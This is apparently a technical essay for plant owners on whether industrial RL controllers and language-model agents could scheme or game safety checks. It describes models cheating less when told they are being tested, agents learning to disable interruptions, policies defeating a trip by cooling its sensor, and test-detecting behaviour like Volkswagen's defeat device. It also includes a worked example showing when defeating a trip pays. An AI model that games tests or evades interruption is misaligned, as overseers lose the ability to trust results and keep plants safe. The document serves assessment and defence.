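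A newer model may be an exception. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. In some runs, a line at the top stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. Testing only with the line would have revealed about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating. The experiment used a single environment, and the result is not evidence about power, but acceptance trials at plants are usually labelled as tests too.

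Models also misjudge their situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated a case where Mythos 5 reasoned, on invalid grounds, that real people it was attacking were simulated. An agent that mistook a live plant for an exercise could do damage without scheming.

### The Darmstadt policy, step by step

Nobody can give DeepMind's tests to the policy that runs the heating network in Darmstadt, because it can't read questions. Any argument that it can't scheme has to rest on how the researchers built and trained it. In some ways that is better evidence than a test result, since it doesn't depend on the policy performing as well as it can.

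The policy lacks situational awareness, the first requirement for scheming that it fails to meet. Its inputs do not include the reward, and none of them refers to a test, an overseer or the policy itself. The policy also had nothing from which to learn the difference between training and operation. "This is training" was true at every step it learned from, so representing that fact would not have increased its reward.

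The policy could still behave differently in operation. For example, it might take an odd action when the electricity price is higher than any in its training data. The cause would be extrapolation, and engineers could reproduce the action offline by feeding in the same price, though to an outsider it could look as if the system had waited for deployment before misbehaving.

Goals beyond the episode look equally unlikely. Lademann and colleagues drew the starting conditions for each seven-day episode pseudo-randomly from their data and set the tank temperatures from predefined ranges, so leaving the tank hot at the end of one simulated week gained the policy nothing in the next. However, they compared training settings by undiscounted reward, which may have favoured policies with slightly longer time horizons. Any such effect seems to have been small, because the policy failed to take advantage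 of electricity prices that rise and fall within a single day.

The remaining possibility is that the policy performs well in order to gain power. Good results might well persuade the researchers to run it for longer or on more equipment. But none of the policy's inputs concern power in this sense, and it has no representation of the researchers, of a later version of itself, or of any authority beyond its four devices. Nothing it computes connects good results with wider use.

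The lack of awareness would be enough to reject scheming, and the other conditions fail independently. The same is probably true of the Yokkaichi controller, but that conclusion is somewhat less certain because the controller's full list of inputs and reward formula are not public.

### A language-model agent on the same network

Suppose the owner of the heating network instead gives the job to a language-model agent and tells it to cut heating costs this winter. The agent can read the plant's documents, query its databases and change temperature targets.

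The agent would very probably have situational awareness. Its training text includes a great deal about how companies train and test language models. Carlsmith expects fairly full awareness by default in systems that do real-world tasks with live information, because awareness helps with the work and the information is available. In this case the agent could read in the commissioning plan its owner supplied that engineers will check each of its changes until 1 March and then let it act alone.

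It is much harder to tell whether the agent has goals that reach beyond its training episodes. An assignment that lasts "this winter" may well be longer than anything its developer rewarded it on. Carlsmith thinks beyond-episode goals are more likely in systems trained towards long-term aims, such as making money for a company over the next year. He also points out that a system may have learned its limits in its own units, such as a hundred clicks per task, and nobody knows how such a limit would carry over to months of plant operation. A long assignment isn't evidence of a misaligned goal, but it does mean that the owner can't rule one out by pointing to a short horizon, as they could with the Darmstadt policy.

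The commissioning plan gives the agent a route to power, because the agent gets more authority if it performs well until March. Unlike the Darmstadt policy, the agent can represent that fact and reason from it. Most new employees are in the same position during probation, and most behave well for ordinary reasons. Neither the opportunity alone nor the results on evaluation awareness show that current models would behave well in a trial in order to misuse the authority they gain.

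One condition very likely holds for the agent, but the other two depend on motives that no inventory records, so the owner can't claim the agent is incapable of scheming. Carlsmith adds that a system that cares only about reward within the episode can still fake good behaviour to get that reward, especially if the episode is long. An agent with no goals beyond the spring could still mislead people all winter about how it was meeting its target.

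### Wrong goals and internal plans in small agents

Narrow controllers may be incapable of scheming, but research on small game-playing agents has undermined one argument people sometimes make for this, that a small network is only a fitted curve and so has no goals and makes no plans.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still cleared the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. In this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, the agents kept their skills but pursued a goal that had coincided with the intended one only during training. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training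 levels greatly reduced the problem.

Goal misgeneralisation could also happen on a plant. If every simulated run of the heated vessel that made good product also had a low feed rate, a policy might learn to keep the feed low, and continue to do so skilfully after a recipe change made that pointless. The policy would then be misaligned even though no designer had written a faulty reward. But anyone watching the CoinRun agents could see them run past the coin, and Carlsmith is explicit that goal misgeneralisation does not on its own amount to scheming.

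More surprisingly, an agent can learn to plan without having a planning procedure built in. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examined an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. For each square of the grid, the researchers used simple linear probes to read two things from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these formed a route through the puzzle, worked out ahead of the moves. When the researchers altered the internal activity to write in a different route, the agent tended to follow it, so the plan was guiding the agent's moves.

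An assessor shouldn't assume that a narrow controller lacks goal-directedness, because even a small policy may contain something that can reasonably be called a plan, and that plan may serve the wrong goal.

A controller's horizon may also be longer than its designers believe. Carlsmith describes 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which each day is one episode, and an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent concerned only with the current episode takes the point. Agents trained with simple policy gradients, which directly adjust a policy towards actions that earned more, learned to do so. Agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's worth, sometimes learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward from later episodes. On a heating network, the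 equivalent would be burning extra gas tonight to leave a hot tank for tomorrow's episode.

Training had pushed those Q-learning agents to provide for the next day, so their true episode was longer than the nominal one. They therefore did not have goals beyond the episode in Carlsmith's sense. Someone judging a controller needs to know how the simulator resets between episodes and which algorithm did the training, as well as the episode length in the vendor's documents.

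Together, the three findings describe a small policy that plans, pursues the wrong goal, and looks further ahead than anyone intended. This is the strongest case against the easy answer, but the policy still isn't a schemer, because a planner can compare only the futures it can represent. For the Sokoban agent, these are arrangements of boxes. To scheme during training, it would also have to represent how a move affects its score, how the score changes its network, and how the changed network plays next month. These effects are real, but they don't appear on the grid, and representing them would not have helped the agent solve more puzzles.

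Bush and colleagues probed for plans about boxes, so their experiment does not itself show that the network contained nothing else. The claim that the network had no knowledge of its training rests on what the agent could observe and what training could reward. That is strong support when the list of a policy's inputs is short and complete, but weaker when the list is incomplete.

### Changes that would reopen the question

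Memory is the least worrying of the likely changes. It can help a controller tell a simulator from a real plant, but it doesn't give the controller the idea of a test. The Sokoban agent, for example, had memory and used it to push boxes.

Continued learning on the plant changes more. In Darmstadt, the random resets between episodes would disappear. A tank left hot at the end of one learning period would still be hot at the start of the next, and the policy's actions would affect the data used to train its successor. Whether this rewards a longer horizon depends on the algorithm. Engineers can test this with little effort by copying the experiment with the points. They would build a simulated plant where giving up some reward today leads to more tomorrow, run the proposed algorithm on it, and see which choice it learns. If it learns to wait, the policy's horizon is longer than engineers would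 infer from the documents, although the policy still has no knowledge of why waiting leads to more reward.

Broad pretraining matters most because it supplies the concepts that the Sokoban agent had no use for. A vendor might take a language model and retrain it to read twenty measurements and return four valve positions. Judged by its connections, this would be a narrow controller, and the inventory would list the same few inputs and actions as for a small policy trained from scratch. But it might retain much of what the language model had learned about how people train, test and replace AI systems. Its inputs would contain little information about its own situation, but Carlsmith's open question about self-locating information is especially relevant here, since a system that already understands training in general may need very little of it.

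The inventory should therefore record what the model was before it became a controller. If it was a language model, the list of inputs no longer shows that the controller lacks situational awareness. Nobody can test for awareness through four valve positions, but the vendor could test the original language model before retraining it. If that model showed situational awareness, the owner could no longer argue that the controller is unable to scheme, however few valves it can move.

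## Checking whether a controller has learned to avoid trips

A controller that cannot scheme may still learn to keep a trip from firing. It can learn this without any concept of a trip, as long as its reward falls when one occurs. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a game-playing agent that learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

On the heated vessel, a policy could reduce high-temperature trips by closing the steam valve a little as the liquid passes 130 °C. This removes the hazard, and any owner would want it. The policy could also use bursts of cold feed to cool only the thermometer that triggers the trip, which leaves the hazard in place. If the reward counts only trips, training favors neither method unless one costs less.

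### When defeating a trip pays

Suppose the controller earns a reward *r* for each step that the vessel runs, a trip occurs with probability *p* at each of those steps, and each trip stops production for *D* steps that earn nothing. Each running step then brings an average of *pD* steps of downtime with it, so the long-run average reward is

$$\bar r=\frac{r}{1+pD}$$

With *D* = 50, three ways of running the vessel compare as follows.

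| Way of running | Reward per running step | Trip probability per step | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the limit | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Near the limit | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Near the limit, with the trip's sensor cooled | 1.08 | 0.0005 | 1.05 |

Running near the limit is a poor policy on its own. The last row adds an action that lowers the sensor reading but not the hazard, with a penalty of 0.02 per step. Trips become 20 times rarer, and the best policy is now to run near the limit and defeat the trip. Over 10,000 running steps, the liquid would still get hot enough to need the trip about 100 times. The trip would fire about 5 times, leaving only the relief valve for the other 95. Anyone who compared only trip counts would see a 95% improvement over running near the limit without the added action.

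A heavier penalty for trips doesn't reliably fix this. If the penalty is less than about 2 steps, the best policy is to run near the limit and accept the trips. Between 2 and 160 steps, the best policy is to defeat the trip, and it is to run safely only above 160. So a designer who sees too many trips and raises the penalty may get a policy that hides the hazard instead of removing it. If the action could stop the trip from ever firing, no penalty would be large enough, because the average would be 1.08 regardless of the penalty.

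*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) connects failures of this kind to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a toy version in which an agent that should water tomato plants can use a bucket to make them all appear watered.

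A real controller can learn this only if it can cool the area around the trip's thermometer separately from the rest of the vessel. That may be impossible if the thermometer sits in the middle of a well-stirred vessel. The simulator also has to model how the local cooling affects the sensor. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* simulates a perfectly mixed polymerisation reactor, which has the same temperature everywhere, so a policy trained on it could gain nothing by cooling one spot.

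Starting from safe running, the bursts alone would reduce the average from 1.00 to 0.98, and moving near the limit alone would reduce it to 0.73. Only the combination would raise the average, so training that improves the policy in small steps could easily miss it. Training is more likely to find the bursts if a half-trained policy already runs too hot, because they would then help immediately.

The example also assumes that the simulator leaves out the accident. Suppose one in a hundred missed trips caused an accident that stopped the plant for 10,000 steps. The average for defeating the trip would fall to 0.55, and safe running would be best again. But a designer who ends each simulated episode at the trip has little reason to model a burst vessel.

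### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

The closest problem in AI safety research is how to interrupt a learning agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Orseau, at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

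Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, and not as part of the task. Whether the robot then learns to avoid interruptions depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

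$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning computes its target as if the best available action comes next, so the estimated value of reaching a state does not fall when an operator forces a worse action there. Sarsa's target uses the action that came next, even if an operator forced it, so Sarsa learns low values for states where operators often step in. The correction is to draw the next action in Sarsa's target from its own policy, ignoring the action the operator forced.

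The paper illustrates this with a two-state example. An agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by passing through a second state, where an operator may force an action that gives no reward. With a discount of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 in total, and passing through is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if the operator interrupts at least half the time. Q-learning would still choose the second state, but an agent that takes the interruptions into account will stay put for good, so the operator will never interrupt it again.

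Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) test for this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. It must pass through a cell that, half the time, holds it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. Stepping on a button elsewhere in the grid disables this interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if uninterrupted, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. An interrupted agent scores −100, so the direct route averages −29, and pressing the button raises the average score by 67 points per episode. Leike and colleagues judge the agent by a second score, which it never sees and which counts only uninterrupted episodes. The direct route does better on that score by 4 points.

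Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained four algorithms on this test. Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa learned to leave the button alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to press it, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that score highest. Because an evolution strategy uses only the total score, interruptions that lower the total affect what it learns. In another environment, with just three states, the evolution strategy learned to behave properly in the simulation that a supervisor checked and to exploit a flaw in the real task.

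A second test shows a drawback of ignoring interruptions. The agent can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while the two that had disabled it did not. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions ignores harmful changes as well as interruptions. On a plant, such an algorithm might never learn that the steam valve sticks.

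Langlois and Everitt also cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. A learned filter is easier to defeat than a trip with its own thermometer and valve, but the agent needed only ordinary training to find the weakness.

### Why a plant trip is different

These results apply only partly to plants. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption replaces the agent's action and changes nothing else. A trip shuts off the steam and leaves the vessel idle until someone resets it. The controller earns no reward during that time, whatever it does, so even Q-learning will give the tripped state a low value and learn to avoid whatever leads to it.

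The proof for Q-learning also requires that some interruptions fail to happen, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, so that the agent can keep learning what happens without them. Nobody will let a real vessel pass 140 °C for that purpose. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and must be able to get from any state to any other, which it cannot do once the vessel has burst.

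The choice of algorithm also matters. Leike and colleagues say that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. The Darmstadt researchers trained their heating policy with one of these methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Orseau and Armstrong note that if engineers freeze a policy before installation, an easier option is to train it without interruptions and add them afterwards. A policy trained without trips can't have learned to avoid them. But unless the reward penalises overheating itself, the policy will also have no incentive to stay below 140 °C. Safe interruptibility makes the controller indifferent to the trip, but the owner also wants it to respond to the hazard.

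A designer can come closer to the intended behavior by penalizing the hazard directly. In a simulator, the penalty can depend on the true temperature of the hottest liquid, even if neither the policy nor the trip has a sensor there. In the worked example, each hazard would then carry a 50-step penalty whether or not the trip fired. Defeating the trip would lower the average from 0.73 to 0.72, while safe running would average 1.00. This works only as well as the simulator predicts where the hottest liquid is.

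Planned shutdowns are a separate problem. A good controller should bring the vessel to a convenient state before a maintenance stop, which it can't do if it ignores the stop altogether. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

### The penalty for ending an episode in Darmstadt

The Darmstadt heating policy faced a harsher rule in training than it does in operation. Its training reward included a penalty for ending an episode, which presumably happened when the buffer tank left its temperature limits. On the real network, leaving the limits only suspends the policy until the fallback restores the temperature.

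The penalty appears to be an incentive to avoid the fallback, but the designers also needed it to offset what a policy gains by ending an episode early. Most of the reward consists of costs, so a policy that ends an episode early avoids the costs of the remaining days. In the 90-day simulation, the policy's total reward was −1,345, or about −105 a week. If training used the same scale, and ignoring the discount, a penalty much smaller than 105 would have made it worthwhile to end a seven-day episode on the first day. A much larger one would have taught the policy to stay away from the limits at considerable expense. An owner should therefore ask whether there was a penalty and how large it was.

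The controller should stay within the limits by keeping the whole tank warm enough, but it could instead learn to maintain only the mid-tank reading that triggers the fallback. In the real trial, the temperature shortfall was at the top of the tank, which the fallback does not check. The simulator's errors are enough to explain the shortfall, but plotting the top and mid-tank readings together would be an easy way to check whether the controller was maintaining only the latter.

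Lademann and colleagues evaluated the policy without ending the run at a violation, because that is how the network operates. This is sensible, but time spent under the fallback then counts towards the policy's results, so a policy could score well partly because the old rules kept taking over. The number of takeovers and the length of each should appear beside the score.

### Policies that lean on overrides

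Designers often place a program called a *safety filter* between the policy and the plant to check each proposed action and replace the dangerous ones. If the policy is not penalized for these overrides, it may come to depend on them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and run behind the same ideal filter can perform as well in the long run as the best safe policy. An ideal filter blocks every action that could make a later failure unavoidable, and no others.

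The policy is safe only while the filter stays the same. In training, a proposal to open the steam valve fully at 139 °C earns the same reward as the action the filter substitutes for it, so the policy has no reason to stop making that proposal. If a technician bypasses the filter, the next such proposal goes straight to the valve.

An owner who uses the high-temperature trip as the filter makes a protection layer part of the control system. If the trip fails once in 100 demands and the vessel places one demand on it a year, a dangerous event gets past it about once a century. With ten demands a year, that happens about once a decade, even though the trip is as reliable as before.

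Researchers disagree about the best remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the value estimator on the action the plant actually executed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training term that pulls the policy's proposals towards the filter's replacements, so that the filter intervenes less often and makes smaller changes. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. *RECREG* (2026) argues that this does not solve the problem, and it changes the learning rule instead. The two may disagree because Oh and colleagues' proof assumes a filter that is perfect from the start, while *RECREG* learns its backup policy at the same time as the main one.

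*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests another option, which is to use the filter early in training and gradually lift it as the policy becomes safe on its own. This is harmless in a simulator, and it would expose a policy that had been relying on the filter. It also addresses another weakness identified in the survey, that a policy trained behind a filter never encounters some of the states the filter blocks.

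Any reward for avoiding overrides brings back the original problem. If the filter relies on a thermometer that the policy can cool, the policy can earn the reward by changing its proposals or cooling the thermometer. Designers who want fewer overrides should first make sure that the controller can't influence the filter's sensors.

### Controllers built to prevent a shutdown

Some controllers are designed to avoid a shutdown. When a submarine's reactor loses a coolant pump, its protection system may drop the control rods and stop the reactor (a SCRAM). This is safe for the reactor but can endanger the submarine. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to keep such a reactor running at limited power without the pump, using the flow that arises because hot water is lighter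 than cold.

The work was entirely in simulation. Eight heaters stand in for the reactor, four in each of two pipe loops, and the policy switches them on and off as the submarine tilts. The policy receives the tilt angle and each loop's temperature for the current step and the two previous steps. The reward is the number of heaters that are on, minus a fixed penalty whenever the temperature reaches the limit.

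The policy avoids the shutdown in the desirable way, by keeping the water cool enough, and has no obvious way to cool a thermometer without cooling the water. But the penalty is zero just below the limit, so training pushes the policy close to that limit. Montana and colleagues approximated the policy with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that matched its choices up to 97% of the time. One rule turned heaters off above 337.45 K, about half a degree below the 338 K limit.

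Montana and colleagues also tested the policy with errors in its temperature readings, choosing the errors to make the best action as unclear as possible. They had trained it with errors of 1 K, and after an initial transient it kept the temperature below the limit with errors of 4 K. That is encouraging, but a thermometer that always reads 1 K low is a different and more ordinary fault. With a margin of half a degree, that fault could put the water over the limit while every reading looked acceptable. Training against the chosen errors also made the policy less cautious near the limit than training with random errors did, which most engineers would not expect from robustness training.

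The decision tree also showed that the policy would turn on all eight heaters at certain combinations of temperatures, where one loop was much hotter than the other. The physics of the simulated loop prevents those combinations, so training never corrected the mistake. Montana and colleagues consider this arguably not a concern, but it would matter if a fault produced such a combination or made the sensors report one.

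Before anyone writes the reward, people should decide whether continuing to run is safer than shutting down. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) describe a similar case, in which a self-driving car delays handing control to a human driver until it has slowed enough for the handover to be safe. Delaying is sometimes right, but a controller rewarded for it will also delay when it shouldn't, unless the reward or an independent limit accounts for those cases.

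### The limits of constrained training

Vendors may answer these concerns by saying that they trained the policy with safety constraints. In the usual form, the designer defines a cost *c*, such as 1 for each minute above 140 °C, and training looks for the policy with the most reward whose expected total cost stays within a budget *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

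If we ignore the discount, a budget of one minute per shift allows a policy that exceeds the 140 °C limit for one minute in every shift, but also one that stays within the limit for 99 shifts and then exceeds it for 100 minutes in the next. Oh et al. object to this kind of training because it can permit rare catastrophic failures.

A stricter version, which Bloor and colleagues use to set out the control problem, limits the probability of a violation at each step. Even then, the risk can add up over many steps. If the limit is one in a thousand per minute and the minutes are independent, the chance of at least one violation in an eight-hour shift can be as high as 38%.

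Constrained training does help. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on simulations of a paper machine and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark chemical plant. It subjected policies to sensor noise, delays and other disturbances, and measured what share of the policies cleared for use were unsafe. The figure was 29% for plain PPO and between 11% and 14% for three constrained methods. Conventional PID controllers, at 22%, did better than plain PPO but worse than the constrained methods.

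None of this guarantees anything about a quantity the designer didn't constrain. If the designer constrains the number of trips, a policy that cools the thermometer that triggers them satisfies the constraint more easily than a policy that runs equally hot but leaves the thermometer alone. The constraint has to apply to the hazard itself, and the simulator has to represent the hazard separately from the sensor.

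### Checks an owner can make

The first check is to read the reward in both the code and the written description. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* describes a penalty of 1,000 for thermal runaway (a reaction overheating out of control), applied when the reactor temperature falls below −50 °C. The equation instead applies the penalty when the temperature *error* is below −50. If the error means target minus measurement, the penalty starts 50 degrees above a target of 350 or 355 K, which is 400 K or more. The paper puts the start of a runaway at about 365 K, so the penalty would come long after the controller could have done anything about it. This may be just an error in the write-up, but an owner would need to know which version trained the policy.

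The audit should identify every reward term that changes when a trip or override occurs, and compare its size with the reward the policy can gain by running hotter. It should also cover the discount. One of the algorithms in the same paper used a discount of 0.9 with half-hour steps, so a reward one day later counts for less than 1% of a reward now. Training with that discount gives a policy almost no incentive to prefer a trip that stops production for a day over one that stops it for a month. Bragg and Habli argue that the choice of rewards and costs critically affects safety, and treat it as part of the safety argument for the whole system. The vendor therefore shouldn't change the reward at the next retraining without telling anyone.

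Engineers can next use a simulator that models the hazard and the trip's sensor separately to search for actions that change the sensor's reading without changing the hazard. They train a second policy with the same inputs and actions as the installed policy, and reward it only for the gap between the temperature of the hottest liquid and the trip's reading. If the second policy can't open a gap of more than a degree or two after thorough training, the installed policy probably can't either, provided the simulator is accurate. If it opens a gap of 15 degrees, the engineers know which valve movements to look for in the installed policy's records. They can then confirm the gap on the real vessel, at a safe temperature, with a temporary thermometer placed well away from the trip's sensor.

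Jang and colleagues' method can reduce the number of simulation runs such searches need by concentrating them near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It needed 152 runs, compared with 185 to 320 for rival methods. It varies outside conditions such as noise and delay, so engineers would have to add the controller's influence on the sensors to the search. The results hold only for conditions like those assumed. When the real mix of conditions differed from the assumed one by 30%, the share of unsafe policies that the method cleared rose from 4.4% to 19.4%.

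After installation, the useful records are the time spent near each limit and the frequency of overrides. Jang and colleagues report the share of runs that trigger the conventional fallback, which is a good figure to ask any vendor for. Trips are too rare for their count alone to be informative. If a trip used to fire once a year on average, there is a 37% chance of a year without one even if nothing has changed. Engineers can measure the time within five degrees of the trip point every day and compare it with the old controller's record at similar production rates. More time near the limit together with fewer trips is the combination to investigate first.

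## Checking whether a controller could hide what it does

A trip count can look good because the controller has learned to influence the trip's sensor, and a test result can look good because the controller behaves differently during the test. A language model that behaved differently might have recognised the evaluation and be knowingly deceiving its testers. A narrow controller has no concept of an evaluation, but it can respond to any input that differs under test conditions, and the test result would mislead the owner just as badly.

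A controller can come to behave differently in testing than in operation, without any awareness of doing so, when its inputs differ between the two, behaving differently gives it an advantage, and policies that do badly in the test are corrected or discarded.

Suppose a vendor trains 100 policies for the heated vessel from different random starting points. (The numbers are invented.) In the acceptance test, the feed stays constant for two hours and the liquid must not pass 130 °C. In ordinary operation, the feed varies. Of the 100 policies, 88 always run hot, which makes more product, and 10 always run cooler. The other 2, by an accident of training, run cool when the feed is steady and hot when it varies. The test eliminates the 88. Of the remaining 12, the vendor installs the policy that makes the most product in ordinary operation, which is one of the 2.

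Nobody wrote a test detector, and no policy learned from the test. Removing any one of the conditions changes the outcome. If the engineers had copied the test's feed rates from ordinary days, the 2 policies that run hot in ordinary operation but pass the test would have failed along with the other 88. If running hot made no extra product, the vendor would have no reason to prefer those 2 and would install one of them about one time in six. If the vendor had chosen a policy on output alone before testing it, it would have chosen among the 90 that run hot in ordinary operation, and the test would have exposed 88 of them. But if the vendor then responded to a failure by retraining until a policy passed, it would again be selecting for policies that pass the test.

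### Volkswagen's defeat device

The best-documented controller that behaved differently under test was in Volkswagen's diesel cars, although people designed it to do so. Regulators tested cars on a chassis dynamometer, which holds a car in place while its wheels turn. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that the car had to follow a standard, published speed curve so that anyone could repeat the test fairly. One American test cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles, and hardly any real journey matches its speed curve.

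In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the US Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), they realised they could not meet the limits and also attract enough customers, so they used software that detected the published driving cycles used in emissions tests. During a test, the engine ran in a mode that met the standard. On the road, the software cut back the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

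Part of the reason for behaving differently was mechanical. Sending exhaust gas back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint that gives the filter's life as 50,000 miles under normal load, when the company needed 120,000.

The software needed few signals. Elapsed time and distance travelled were among the main ones, and an engine computer has both anyway. Contag and colleagues also found a timer-based device in a Fiat 500X. When there is only one test and its conditions are precisely defined, detecting it is a trivial programming task, according to *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023). ("Software doping" is the term for hidden behaviour that serves a manufacturer against the interests of users or society.)

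The device also left physical traces. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the exhaust system was being damaged by too much driving in test mode. In 2014 they made the device detect tests more precisely by having the cars start in road mode and adding the steering wheel's angle as a signal. That same year, researchers at West Virginia University published on-road measurements that differed substantially from the laboratory results. Volkswagen's staff still spent more than 18 months offering regulators innocent explanations.

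Sources disagree about whose engineers wrote the code. The Justice Department attributes the design to Volkswagen's engineers, while Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, wrote the code and Volkswagen enabled it. Either way, people who understood the test wrote software to defeat it, so the case is evidence that a controller needs little to tell a test from ordinary driving, but not that training would produce the same behavior.

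### Schneier's thought experiment

The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021) that training could produce a controller that behaves differently under test. He imagines asking an AI to design engine software for maximum performance that still passes the emissions test. The AI might arrive at Volkswagen's solution without understanding, as a human designer would have to, that it was cheating, unless its programmers had also made it a goal not to behave differently under test. This is a thought experiment, and Schneier did not run an optimiser.

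An engine controller could plausibly hide what it does during an emissions test. A policy that always runs clean passes the test but loses performance, and one that always runs dirty fails. A policy that runs clean only when its inputs resemble the test passes and keeps nearly all the performance, so it scores highest under the request as written. An optimiser can select this policy by comparing scores, without representing why its score is higher.

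But the argument depends on the designer's choice to train the optimiser on both test drives and ordinary drives while penalising emissions only on the test drives. A simulator can calculate emissions on every drive without extra work. If the designer penalised them everywhere, the optimiser would gain nothing by running clean only in the test. That strategy succeeds because the designer asked for a controller that passes the test, while people wanted clean air.

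Schneier argues that an AI can find such a solution only where someone has put the rules, the goal and the feedback in a form a computer can use, which is why most examples come from simulations. He thinks the ambiguity of most other systems protects them for now. A plant controller mostly lacks that protection, because engineers often train it in a simulator with an explicit reward.

A well-meaning designer could recreate the emissions case on the heated vessel. Worried about the acceptance test, the designer adds it to the simulator as a separate type of episode, with a heavy penalty for exceeding 130 °C, and rewards all other episodes for output alone. Training would then favour a policy that keeps the vessel cool whenever the feed is steady and runs it hot the rest of the time. Applying the same temperature penalty to every episode removes this incentive.

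### Digital organisms that stopped copying themselves

Something close to Schneier's scenario had already happened by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs on computers. One is about an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete. Organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and he tried to prevent faster copying because it would have confused the results.

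Ofria's system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They passed the test this way and then copied themselves quickly in the normal environment.

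All three conditions held. The fixed inputs distinguished the test from other conditions, fast copying was an advantage everywhere else, and the system deleted mutants based on what they did in the test. A mutation that happened to halt copying on those inputs protected the program carrying it from deletion, and that program's descendants multiplied. These programs had no knowledge of Ofria or of being tested. They weren't trained by reinforcement learning, but the selection worked in much the same way as a vendor's choice among candidate policies.

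Ofria then gave the test inputs the same random distribution as the normal environment. That helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its surviving descendants could then copy themselves faster. So an organism could pass a short test without recognising it.

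The same arithmetic applies to plant trials. A controller that runs dangerously hot in one shift out of 20, at random, has a 77% chance of getting through a five-shift trial without doing so. The trial would need 59 shifts to bring that chance below 5%.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by dropping the separate test. The system tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removed, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

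### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

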